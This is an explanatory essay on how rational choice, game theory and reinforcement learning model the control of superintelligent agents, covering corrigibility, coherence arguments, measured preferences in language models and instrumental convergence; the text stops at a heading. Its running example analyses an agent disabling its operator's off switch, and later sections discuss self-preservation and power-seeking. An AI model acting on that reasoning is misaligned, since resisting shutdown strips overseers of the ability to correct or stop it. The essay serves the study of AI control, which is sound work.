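# Rational choice, game theory and reinforcement learning as frameworks for controlling superintelligent agents

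## Three ways to model an agent, and what it means to control one

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions based on what it observes. Thermostats, chess programs, robots and people are all agents. A superintelligent agent would be one that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. None exists yet to experiment on, so researchers studying whether people could correct or stop one rely largely on mathematical models of agents in general. Rational choice theory describes an agent in terms of its preferences. Game theory describes it in terms of its relations with other agents, who have their own interests. Reinforcement learning, the main technique for training today's AI agents, describes it in terms of a numerical reward.

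These frameworks have a common ancestry. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, traces it to Aristotle's remark that people deliberate about means and take the end for granted. In 1662 Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty, arguing that people should maximize the expected value of the outcome, which is the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. Pierre de Montmort noticed in 1713 that a player in a game may have to act at random to keep an opponent guessing. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in Arnauld's average with utility, an internal measure of worth. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern combined these ideas in 1944 in an axiomatic theory that still underlies much of economics. The same idea of rationality prevailed among the founders of AI, who considered a machine intelligent to the extent that its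 actions were likely to achieve its objectives. Russell calls this the standard model, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

### A choice between options

One small example fits all three frameworks. An agent earns 1 unit at each step while it is running and 0 once it is off, and off is permanent. It discounts the future by a factor of 0.9 per step, so a unit one step away is worth 0.9 now and a unit two steps away is worth 0.81. Running forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and being off is worth 0.

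An operator holds a switch that turns the agent off. The agent can leave the switch alone or spend one step disabling it. The agent earns nothing in that step but then runs undisturbed forever, so disabling the switch is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

A rational choice theorist sees two options here, with an uncertain fact (will the operator press?) that settles what each leads to. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome to represent the agent's preferences, and the expected utility of an option is the probability-weighted average of those numbers:

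EU(option) = Σ P(outcome, given the option) × U(outcome)

Suppose the operator decides once, right now, and presses the switch with probability q. Leaving the switch alone has expected utility 10 × (1 − q), and disabling it has expected utility 9. An expected utility maximizer always chooses the option with the highest expected utility, so it disables the switch when q is above 0.1. For example, at q = 0.2, leaving the switch alone has expected utility 8, which is less than the 9 from disabling it.

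According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, most decision theorists today treat utility as a measure of preference only. It need not be pleasure or money, and the preferences need not be selfish. A utility of 9 for disabling means that the agent would be indifferent between disabling the switch and a gamble with a 90% chance of running forever and a 10% chance of being off. Multiplying every utility by a billion changes no choice, so it doesn't make the agent more desperate to keep running. The relative spacing of the utilities does matter. If disabling had a utility of 7, the order of the outcomes would be the same, but the agent would accept up to a 30% risk of being off rather than disable the switch.

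The theory takes preferences, options and probabilities as given, so it does not explain why the agent prefers running to being off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only agents whose preferences already obey their axioms. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points to two more gaps. The theory assumes unlimited computing power, since exact maximization over every possible future is computationally infeasible. The same behaviour also fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. An operator who finds the off switch disabled cannot tell from that alone whether the agent puts a high value on running or overestimated the chance that someone would press the switch.

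### A decision process with rewards

In practice the operator can press tomorrow as well as today. A Markov decision process models such a sequence of steps. It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this condition as a restriction on the state, which has to record everything about the past that matters for the future.

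The example has three states: running with a live switch, running with a dead switch, and off. The off state leads only to itself and yields reward 0, and the textbook represents the end of a task the same way. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after each history of observations; here the current state is enough to determine the action. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with later rewards reduced by the discount, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected return from following the policy from that state.

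Let the operator press with probability q at the end of every step in which the agent works with a live switch. If the agent never touches the switch, its value V satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (1 − q) × V

because it earns 1 now and, if nobody presses, faces the same situation again one step later. At q = 0.2 this gives V ≈ 3.6, far below the 9 from disabling. The two are equal at q = 1/81. A risk of a little over 1% per step is now enough to make disabling the better policy, where the one-off choice required 10%.

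The effect is stronger for a more patient agent. With a discount of 0.99, running forever is worth 100, disabling is worth 99, and the threshold drops to 1 in 9,801. These figures assume that disabling the switch always works and takes little reward away from the agent. The threshold would be higher if tampering meant giving up more reward. Still, the figures show how an agent with no special attachment to survival can come to act against its switch, because reward stops when it is off.

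Moving from utility to reward requires an extra assumption. Russell, in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explains that a utility function over whole futures reduces to a discounted sum of rewards if preferences are stationary, which means roughly that the ranking of two futures does not depend on when they begin. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is the stronger claim that rewards of this kind can capture all goals and purposes.

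Reinforcement learning takes the reward signal as given. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places the computation of reward outside the agent, which cannot change it at will. This assumption is safe for a program that plays backgammon but doubtful for an agent that can reach the computer calculating its score. The framework also doesn't specify what goal a trained agent will pursue. The reward of 1 per step is part of the training set-up, and Levine notes that agents often do not adopt the reward as their own goal.

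### A game with the operator

So far the operator has been part of the weather, a fixed probability of bad luck. In a game the operator is a second player with reasons to press or not to press. A game specifies the players, the strategies open to each, and the payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Suppose that the agent's work is useful, and that the operator gains half of whatever the agent earns:

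| | Operator does not press | Operator presses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves the switch alone | agent 10, operator 5 | agent 0, operator 0 |
| Agent disables the switch | agent 9, operator 4.5 | agent 9, operator 4.5 |

In the good equilibrium, at the top left of the table, the agent leaves the switch alone and the operator does not press it. In another equilibrium, which is worse for both, the agent disables the switch and the operator presses it. If the agent expects a press, leaving the switch live would cut its payoff from 9 to 0, and the operator gains nothing by not pressing a disabled switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes this possibility when it defines the subject as the study of how rational players' interactions produce outcomes that perhaps none of them intended. The bad equilibrium is fragile, though, because pressing never leaves the operator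 better off than not pressing. And if the agent moved first and the operator could see its move, the agent could count on the operator to keep a useful machine running.

If the work is harmful and the operator loses half as much as the agent earns, the friendly outcome is no longer an equilibrium. The operator would press the switch if it still worked, so the agent disables it in every equilibrium.

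Game theory thus explains q, which the other two frameworks take as given, but it requires assumptions about what the players know. The Encyclopedia.com article *Game Theory* lists the standard assumptions that the structure of the game is common knowledge and that it is also common knowledge that every player maximizes expected utility. "Common knowledge" means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. People facing a superintelligent agent would probably know neither its payoffs nor all of its possible moves. Game theory also does not explain where payoffs come from, and when there are several equilibria, it often does not determine which one the players will reach.

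### Why the theory came to be applied to machines

Expected utility theory describes people rather badly; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes its faulty predictions about many real-life choices. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in March 2008 that it would describe advanced machines better. His argument, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), starts with an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This agent will drive in circles and waste its resources. Markets and natural selection remove only the irrationalities that some competitor is currently exploiting, but a machine able to rewrite itself would have a reason to remove all of them. At the limit, it would behave like the rational agent in economics textbooks. Omohundro concluded that even a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged, because it could not play chess while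 switched off. The paper behind the talk, Omohundro (2008), makes the more guarded claim that such tendencies will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom was drawn to this approach because it helps with prediction. Nobody can foresee the particular moves of an agent much cleverer than themselves, but some of its behavior may still be predictable. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On that definition, a more intelligent agent is more likely to spot whatever serves its goals, so an observer who knows almost nothing about those goals can still guess at some of the means, such as staying in existence.

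Russell focused on what the standard model leaves out, observing that AI, like economics and statistics, studies how to achieve objectives but assumes that someone has supplied the right ones. Norbert Wiener had warned in 1960 that if people cannot interfere with a machine, they had better be sure of the purpose they put into it. Alan Turing had suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but Russell used Omohundro's argument against this remedy. He proposed instead a machine that is unsure what people want and therefore has an incentive to leave its off-switch working.

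### What control means

Writers on the subject often leave "control" undefined, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This definition concerns people's control over their own lives more than their control over a machine. For example, a farmer who wants to eat but cannot cook lacks control in this sense, even after a great harvest. By this definition, people can lose control to AI that is far from superintelligent, and they might keep control without commanding the AI at all.

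The debate over superintelligent agents is mostly about control in a narrower sense, the lasting ability of people to correct, redirect or stop an agent. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". "Lasting" matters because, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found, definitions differ in how they treat recovery. An operator whose off switch fails for an hour has lost control under the European wording, but not under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, quoted in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

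People can try to control an agent by limiting what it can do. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* calls this capability control, which includes isolating the system, arranging its incentives, restricting its faculties or information, and setting tripwires that halt it at signs of danger. In the running example, the simplest such measure is to delete "disable" from the agent's list of actions. The agent then cannot disable the switch, whatever the value of q and however much it would gain by running.

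They can also shape what the agent wants. The EA Forum's *Motivation selection method* lists Bostrom's four routes, which range from writing the goals down directly to enhancing the intelligence of a system whose motives are already acceptable. In the example, a penalty of 5 for disabling the switch cuts the value of that option from 9 to 4, and in the one-off choice the agent now tolerates a 60% risk that the switch will be pressed. Either limiting the agent's capabilities or shaping its motives would help, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a system must have both the capabilities to undermine control and a propensity to use them. However, a person might supply that propensity by building or instructing a system to escape. Bostrom held that either kind of measure has to be in place before an agent becomes superintelligent. Afterwards, according to a summary published by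 IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the agent could have a decisive strategic advantage over people.

That leaves the power to correct and stop the agent, which requires more than a working switch. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people must also be able to tell that something is going wrong and act before it is too late. The operator in the game knew whether the work was harmful. An operator without that knowledge may not use the switch until the damage is done. Formal authority to shut a system down can also be of little use if an organization has no acceptable way to keep essential services running without it.

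Correcting a superintelligent agent seems to depend on the agent's consent. An agent is corrigible if it accepts and supports correction by its developers, and *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that a corrigible superintelligent agent would be accepting constraints it could overcome. The paper considers three reasons an agent might stay within its constraints and finds a problem with each. The agent might value the constraints, but getting it to do so is the alignment problem again. Its architecture might make evasion impossible at any level of intelligence, but nobody has demonstrated such an architecture. Or it might lack the ability to evade the constraints, but then it is not the kind of agent that prompted the concern.

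The last of these dismissals is too quick. An agent can surpass people at nearly every cognitive task and still have no access to a particular switch, because what it can do depends on its permissions and surroundings as well as its intellect. Valuing the constraints also doesn't bring back the whole alignment problem. Leaving one switch alone requires a much narrower set of preferences than sharing human values in general, and the narrower set may be easier to instil.

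## Must an advanced agent maximize expected utility?

The agent in the switch example disables its off switch because that has higher expected utility. An agent that chose differently might leave the switch alone, so it matters whether capable agents must maximize expected utility. Omohundro thought they would, since any other agent could lose resources through a cycle of choices that leaves it back where it started. His argument combines a theorem with a story about exploitation, and the theorem is much more secure than the story.

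### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Write X ≽ Y if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and X ≻ Y if it strictly prefers X. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. There are four axioms:

- Completeness: for any X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
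- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and some other mixture of them is worse than Y.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected u. Levine notes that u is unique, except that au + b works equally well for any a > 0 and any b.

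The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any outcome in between, the axioms guarantee a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. That p is the outcome's utility (it was 0.9 for disabling the switch). Independence then lets us replace each prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble. This reduces the lottery to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, whose chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

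The theorem concerns the pattern of an agent's choices. A huge lookup table would count as an expected utility maximizer if its entries fitted the axioms, although it calculates nothing. The theorem therefore supports "this AI maximizes expected utility" only in the as-if sense that some utility function fits the system's choices. On a literal reading, the system also stores utilities and probabilities and combines them to decide. On a normative reading, an agent ought to choose this way and is irrational if it doesn't. Even that standard doesn't determine what the agent's goals should be, since an agent that aims to cause harm can satisfy the axioms.

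### The coherence argument

Why would a machine obey the axioms in the first place? Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an online explainer, raises this question early on, since an AI has no reason to care what is popular in textbooks. The usual answer is the coherence argument:

1. If no utility function represents an agent's preferences, the agent is liable to make sequences of choices that leave it worse off, by its own standards, than it could have been.
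2. Training, competition or self-modification will remove this weakness from sufficiently advanced agents.
3. So sufficiently advanced agents will act as if maximizing expected utility.

People often cite "coherence theorems" for the first premise. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023) found that none of the cited theorems establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem, which concerns policies that no other policy beats in every situation, assumes completeness and transitivity. In an earlier paper, Omohundro had promised to derive expected utility "from a lack of vulnerabilities rather than from given axioms", but according to Thornley he overlooked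 completeness and continuity. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, stated the missing claim precisely and proved it false in general.

This is a bigger problem for how people state the argument than for the argument itself. If its assumptions are plausible, an argument based on sure losses can be good without being a theorem.

### A money pump for cyclic preferences

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic choosing between three contracts: a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). The academic prefers A to B and B to C for the prestige, but prefers C to A because a $1,000 difference in salary is large enough to matter. The dean gives the academic A, then charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract: first to C, then to B, then back to A.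 The academic ends up with the original contract and $60 less.

This only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. Suppose the academic knows that exactly these three offers are coming and, for simplicity, that only the last one costs anything, at $20. The academic would accept that last offer, so accepting B at the second offer means ending up with A and $20 less. That is worse than keeping C, so the academic takes C, refuses B, and loses no money.

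Gustafsson's repair is to ask for the money first. The academic holds A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the academic accepts one:

1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free of charge.
3. Swap A for C, free of charge.

The academic could keep A for nothing by refusing all three offers, but foresees taking C at offer 3. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and the academic would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between A minus $20 and B, so the academic pays if the preference for A over B is worth more than $20. (If it is worth less, the dean can charge less.) This scheme relies on the academic's foresight, which defeated the first scheme.

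The academic could resolve to refuse every offer, but would then have to turn down C at the last one despite preferring it to A. An agent with cyclic preferences can escape a money pump only by acting against one of its preferences.

### Why the same trick does not force completeness

An agent's preferences are incomplete if they contain a gap, which is a pair of options where the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If the agent were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg. If there is a gap, it may have no preference even with the dollar added. The agent still has to pick one when offered both, but that doesn't show that it is indifferent.

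*Why Not Subagents?* gives an example of preferences that no utility function fits. Someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. If having no preference meant equal utility, all three pizzas would have the same utility, and the person could not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

An exploiter could try to use this gap to pump money from the agent. Suppose the agent holds the egg. The exploiter offers to swap it for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, and an agent that makes both loses a dollar, but its preferences don't require it to make them. Thornley proposes a simple policy in which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than something it turned down earlier. An agent that has given up the egg for the album will then refuse the egg minus a dollar.

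The policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it knows which offers are coming. Suppose the policy forbade B because the agent had turned down a better option, A, and the only remaining option, C, was worse than B. Then C would also be worse than A, so an agent with foresight would have taken A, but the academic with cyclic preferences cannot avoid the problem this way.

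Gustafsson has a more elaborate scheme for agents with gaps. It starts from the principle that the rational status of a choice depends only on what can still happen, so that an option given up earlier is a sunk cost. An agent that accepts this principle can't count on itself to refuse the egg minus a dollar later on. It therefore has to be cautious now, and avoid any path that might leave it worse off and can't leave it better off. The exploiter then turns this caution against it. The agent again starts with the egg:

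| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What the cautious agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | egg minus $1 | offer 2 | accepts, since refusing might end in the egg minus $2 and can't end in anything it prefers to the egg minus $1 |
| 2 | egg minus $2 | offer 3 | may accept or refuse |
| 3 | album | offer 4 | accepts, since refusing might end in the album minus $1 and can't end in anything it prefers to the album |
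| 4 | album minus $1 | keeps the egg | may accept or refuse |

So the agent pays a dollar for an egg that it could have kept for free. The scheme depends on the sunk-cost principle, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, and Thornley's policy is designed to violate that principle. An agent following the policy refuses offers 1 and 2. If it accepts the album at offer 3, it ends up with the album and has lost nothing. If it refuses the album, it also refuses the album minus a dollar, and it keeps the egg.

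The coherence argument is a prediction about machines, so it is not enough that a perfectly rational agent would ignore what it has already given up, though Gustafsson may well be right about that. A policy in reinforcement learning can depend on the whole history of observations, so a trained agent can take past refusals into account. If training punished sure losses, an agent could avoid the penalty equally well by filling the gaps in its preferences or by remembering what it had turned down. Training may favour the agent with complete preferences because it is simpler, but that is a different argument and would need its own evidence.

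Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for transitivity and independence also assume completeness. For continuity, Gustafsson offers only something close to a money pump.

Petersen turned the defence of incomplete preferences into theorems. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* proposes a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. Under this rule, the agent takes the plans that are acceptable from its current position and rules out any that was strictly worse than another of them at an earlier point. It may choose any plan that remains. Petersen proved that an agent following the rule never takes a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences would permit but not require it to. The result covers agents that keep re-planning and agents that reason backwards from the end. For agents that re-plan, it assumes that the probability of an event does not depend on what the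 agent plans to do afterwards.

Under such rules, each refusal rules out later options, so the agent might eventually behave as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Both plans are open to the mule at the start, but once it is walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that this only moves all the trammelling to the first moment. Petersen and the commenter both seem partly right, since the initial choice is free, but an observer who arrives later will see an agent that looks as if it had preferred hay all along. When the agent meets options it had never considered, Petersen's results still limit how many gaps in its preferences can close. How much this matters depends on what the gaps are used for,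 and a later section discusses a proposal to use them to make an agent accept shutdown.

Risk raises a further problem for incomplete preferences. Suppose one gamble pays the egg plus $1 on heads and the album plus $1 on tails, while another pays the album on heads and the egg on tails. The first gives the same chances of the same prizes plus a dollar, which seems a decisive reason to prefer it. Yet however the coin lands, the second gives the agent a prize it doesn't consider worse than the first gamble's. Francis and Gustafsson examine the conflict between these two principles in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. An agent that was indifferent between egg and album wouldn't have this problem, because it would prefer either one with an extra dollar to the other without it.

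### What obeying the axioms costs

Even if every violation of the axioms opened an agent to some money pump, the second premise would still require that the weakness be worth fixing. An agent loses nothing to a money pump that nobody operates. To operate one, an exploiter has to know the agent's preferences, possess the right goods and make the right offers in the right order. Most real exploitation relies on lies, threats or better information, and an agent whose preferences satisfy every axiom is still vulnerable to all of these.

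A company board that votes by majority can have cyclic preferences. If one director ranks three plans X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, Z, X and the last ranks them Z, X, Y, then a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards in competitive markets still vote by majority, presumably because these cycles rarely do them much harm.

Removing inconsistencies also takes resources that the agent could use to improve its knowledge, and exact consistency over a detailed picture of the world may be more than any computer can manage. An agent that rewrites itself has another reason to hesitate. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any consistent successor has to drop one of these preferences. A successor that ranked A above C would give up resources to swap C for A, which the original agent would consider a change for the worse.

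So agents face some pressure towards coherence, which should be strongest where inconsistencies harm them badly and often. Levine makes a suitably mild version of the selection argument, that competition may favour agents that are well modelled as maximizing an objective. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that designers could choose to build tool-like systems whose preferences are locally consistent but don't fit any overall utility function.

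*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) considers agents that violate the axioms on purpose, because they refuse to take more than a small risk of killing someone, whatever the benefit. In one example, the agent points a revolver at a bystander, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in position, firing kills the bystander but not firing leads to many other deaths. If an empty chamber is in position, firing only frightens the bystander. An agent that knew the chamber was loaded would be forbidden to fire, and one that knew it was empty would have no reason to. An agent that doesn't know faces a 1% risk of killing the bystander, which is small enough to be permissible, and the chance of preventing many deaths then makes firing the better choice. The agent violates independence because it fires when it doesn't know which chamber is in position, though it wouldn't fire if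 it knew, whether the chamber was loaded or empty.

Barrington argues that training would not remove this constraint. Developers could punish the agent for taking an unacceptable risk even when it turned out well, as they might punish a medical system for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient. The agent would then lose no reward by keeping its constraint. This seems correct, but one could reply that such an agent does maximize expected utility, with some of the utility attached to its acts instead of their results. The strength of this reply depends on what may count as an outcome.

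### Any behaviour maximizes something

If outcomes can include everything an agent does along the way, then every agent maximizes some utility function. Take any policy that prescribes a definite action at each point and, for each complete history h of observations and actions, set

U(h) = 1 if every action in h is the one the policy prescribes, and U(h) = 0 otherwise.

Following the policy has expected utility 1, the maximum possible. The construction works for a robot that only twitches and for the academic who paid the dean $60. On this account, the academic places a high value on holding C after the first swap, B after the second and A after the third.

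The as-if claim predicts nothing unless the utility function is limited in some way. If utility depends only on, say, money or the final state of the world, the claim makes some predictions, but they depend heavily on that limit, which must be justified separately.

Money-pump arguments also need a limit on how finely outcomes can be distinguished. Without one, the academic could insist that keeping A after paying is a different and better outcome than keeping A for free. Gustafsson rules this out by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. This is reasonable for people, since they agree to some extent on what is worth caring about. It is less clear how to apply it to a machine, which might have learned in training to care about the order of events or about following instructions. Whether such a machine has suffered a loss depends on what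 it cares about, which is something the coherence argument was supposed to help us work out.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid the problem by making goal-directedness a matter of degree. Their score for a policy π compares two ways in which it might have arisen, for example

G(π) = P(π, if chosen to be near-optimal for a random reward function) / P(π, if chosen at random).

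A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most states, so an agent has to plan ahead to earn them. On this measure, a policy scores well only if optimizing for a sparse reward is much more likely to produce it than choosing a policy at random. Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 small decision processes, each with ten states and four actions, solved half of them and assigned random policies to the rest. A simple classifier could partly tell the two kinds of policy apart, mostly by whether the policy stayed put in a state. They also fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B, applying a training signal to either one word fragment per text or every word fragment. A classifier using the model's internal activations could detect which signal they had used, even on a different set of problems. The second experiment shows that training leaves traces inside a model, but it is far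 from showing that the model has a goal.

### Why behaviour alone cannot reveal an agent's goals

Even with a sensible limit on utility functions, an observer could not separate an agent's goals from its beliefs. In the one-off choice, an agent that saw a 20% chance of the switch being pressed compared an expected utility of 8 for leaving the switch alone with 9 for disabling it.

Another agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a press. Its utilities are 1.6 times as large if nobody presses and 0.4 times as large if somebody does:

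- leaving the switch alone: 0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 0 = 8
- disabling it: 0.5 × 14.4 + 0.5 × 3.6 = 9

The two agents would also agree about any other option, because only the product of probability and utility affects a choice, and 0.8 × 1 = 0.5 × 1.6 while 0.2 × 1 = 0.5 × 0.4. An observer therefore can't tell from their choices which agent thinks a press is unlikely and which thinks it quite likely but cares less about what happens in that case.

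More can be recovered about an agent's beliefs if its utility function is known. Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that applies to such agents if they perform well however an experimenter alters their surroundings. For example, an agent might choose between two treatments when a hidden variable determines which one works. If an experimenter sets the probability of that variable and gradually raises it, the agent will switch treatments at some point. The treatments have equal expected utility there, and the resulting equation can be solved for the agent's estimate of their effects. Repeating this procedure recovers a causal model of everything relevant to the agent's utility. The model is exact if the agent always chooses optimally, and for small shortfalls from optimal choice, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The theorem assumes that the agent's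 decision doesn't alter the environment it is reasoning about, which excludes much of what a powerful agent would do.

Mistakes add a third unknown. People's behaviour fits the hypothesis that they competently pursue what they want no better than the hypothesis that they systematically work against it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler explanations doesn't settle the matter. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) models preferences separately from planning and from expectations about a partner. In a repeated game, a language model that shares might be generous, or it might expect retaliation if it doesn't. To learn which, a researcher has to make assumptions about how it plans or get information from a source other than its choices.

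### What researchers have measured in language models

Researchers have nevertheless begun to test whether language models have coherent preferences. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, collected 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They gave pairs of these to 18 open and 5 proprietary models, asked which state each model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They put the options in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a statistical model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x):

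P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the difference into a probability. A better fit means that a model's choices come closer to a single consistent ranking, and larger models fitted better. Cycles among randomly drawn triples of outcomes also became rarer as models grew, falling below 1% of triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that coin flips would produce.

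This is good evidence that large models have something like a stable ranking, but weaker evidence that they satisfy the axioms. Mazeika and colleagues treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with a gap between two options might choose each about half the time, just as an indifferent agent would. Thornley's test could distinguish a gap from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option and checking whether the answers shift. Pooling the answers from both orders also makes a model that always answers "A" look indifferent. Finally, a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether a model's choices under risk satisfy independence and continuity.

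The models were also choosing between hypothetical outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, which included sorting lists, inventing metaphors, answering questions from Quora and starting on pieces of professional work. More capable models again had fewer cycles and stronger preferences. Most models were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task when it was tedious than when it was creative. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the asker would not want to hear. A model would typically choose its favourite type of question over its least favourite 97% of the time. The models' preferences were less alike for professional work than for questions.

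Wang and colleagues mention a concurrent study by Yamin and colleagues (2026) that also compared models' stated preferences with their choices but found only moderate coherence.

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences were more consistent across different versions of the same comparison. Wang and colleagues, however, found that several models strongly favoured whichever option was in a particular position, and they had to remove this effect statistically before computing their scores. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct test of whether a model's choice depends on the label attached to an option. A model that is indifferent between two options and has no bias towards the first should give each label half the probability, and researchers can read those probabilities straight from the model. The models studied by Wang and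 colleagues also preferred well-written questions to badly written ones, which is harder to judge. This is an inconsistency if the wording is only a way of presenting the question, but an ordinary preference if the wording is part of what the model values.

*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) found that models' judgments about priced offers also failed to fit a fixed dollar value for each item, which is the sort of consistency a money pump would test. The models were judging users' preferences on their behalf, so the result is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

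Mazeika and colleagues also report that models have internal structures that rank outcomes. If so, that would support part of the literal reading, since the utilities would exist inside the model as well as in the researchers' statistics. A maximizer would also have to act on its utilities, and there is little evidence that models do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes a gap between models' measured utilities and their behaviour. It cites Slama and colleagues (2026), who found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on task performance. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), whom Wang and colleagues cite, tried to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. A system that ranks outcomes consistently but works no harder for those it ranks highest is still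 some way from Omohundro's chess robot, which he expected to resist being unplugged.

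## Does rationality alone make an agent seek power?

Omohundro's argument about the chess robot hardly depends on chess, since a robot that wanted to make coffee or prove theorems would seem to have the same reason to resist being unplugged. It is doubtful that capable agents must maximize expected utility, but suppose one does. What could we predict about it without knowing its final goal, meaning what it wants as an end in itself?

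Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be. If he was right, we can't infer what an agent wants from the fact that it is superintelligent. We would have to predict its behavior from what it would need to achieve its final goal, whatever that is.

### Useful things and pursued things

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis has two parts:

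1. There are several things whose attainment would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations".
2. Therefore many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.

His list contains self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Later writers often group these together as power.

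In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow denies that the second part follows from the first. He points out that a billion dollars would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much time and they would probably fail. An agent that only wants to bring you milk as soon as possible would be slower if it stopped to gather resources. One could reply that a superintelligent agent would acquire resources easily. Gallow answers that what an agent gives up by acquiring them depends on what it wants, which we don't know. That seems only partly right, since the chance of success also depends on the agent's ability.

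Agents also have more than one goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a person who could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because they also care about other people and the law. Power-seeking also comes in degrees. Someone who works for a salary is seeking power of a kind, but an argument for catastrophe needs agents that would seek enough of it to disempower humanity permanently. Even the first part of the thesis is less clear than it looks, because it needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, as Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*.

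### Counting goals

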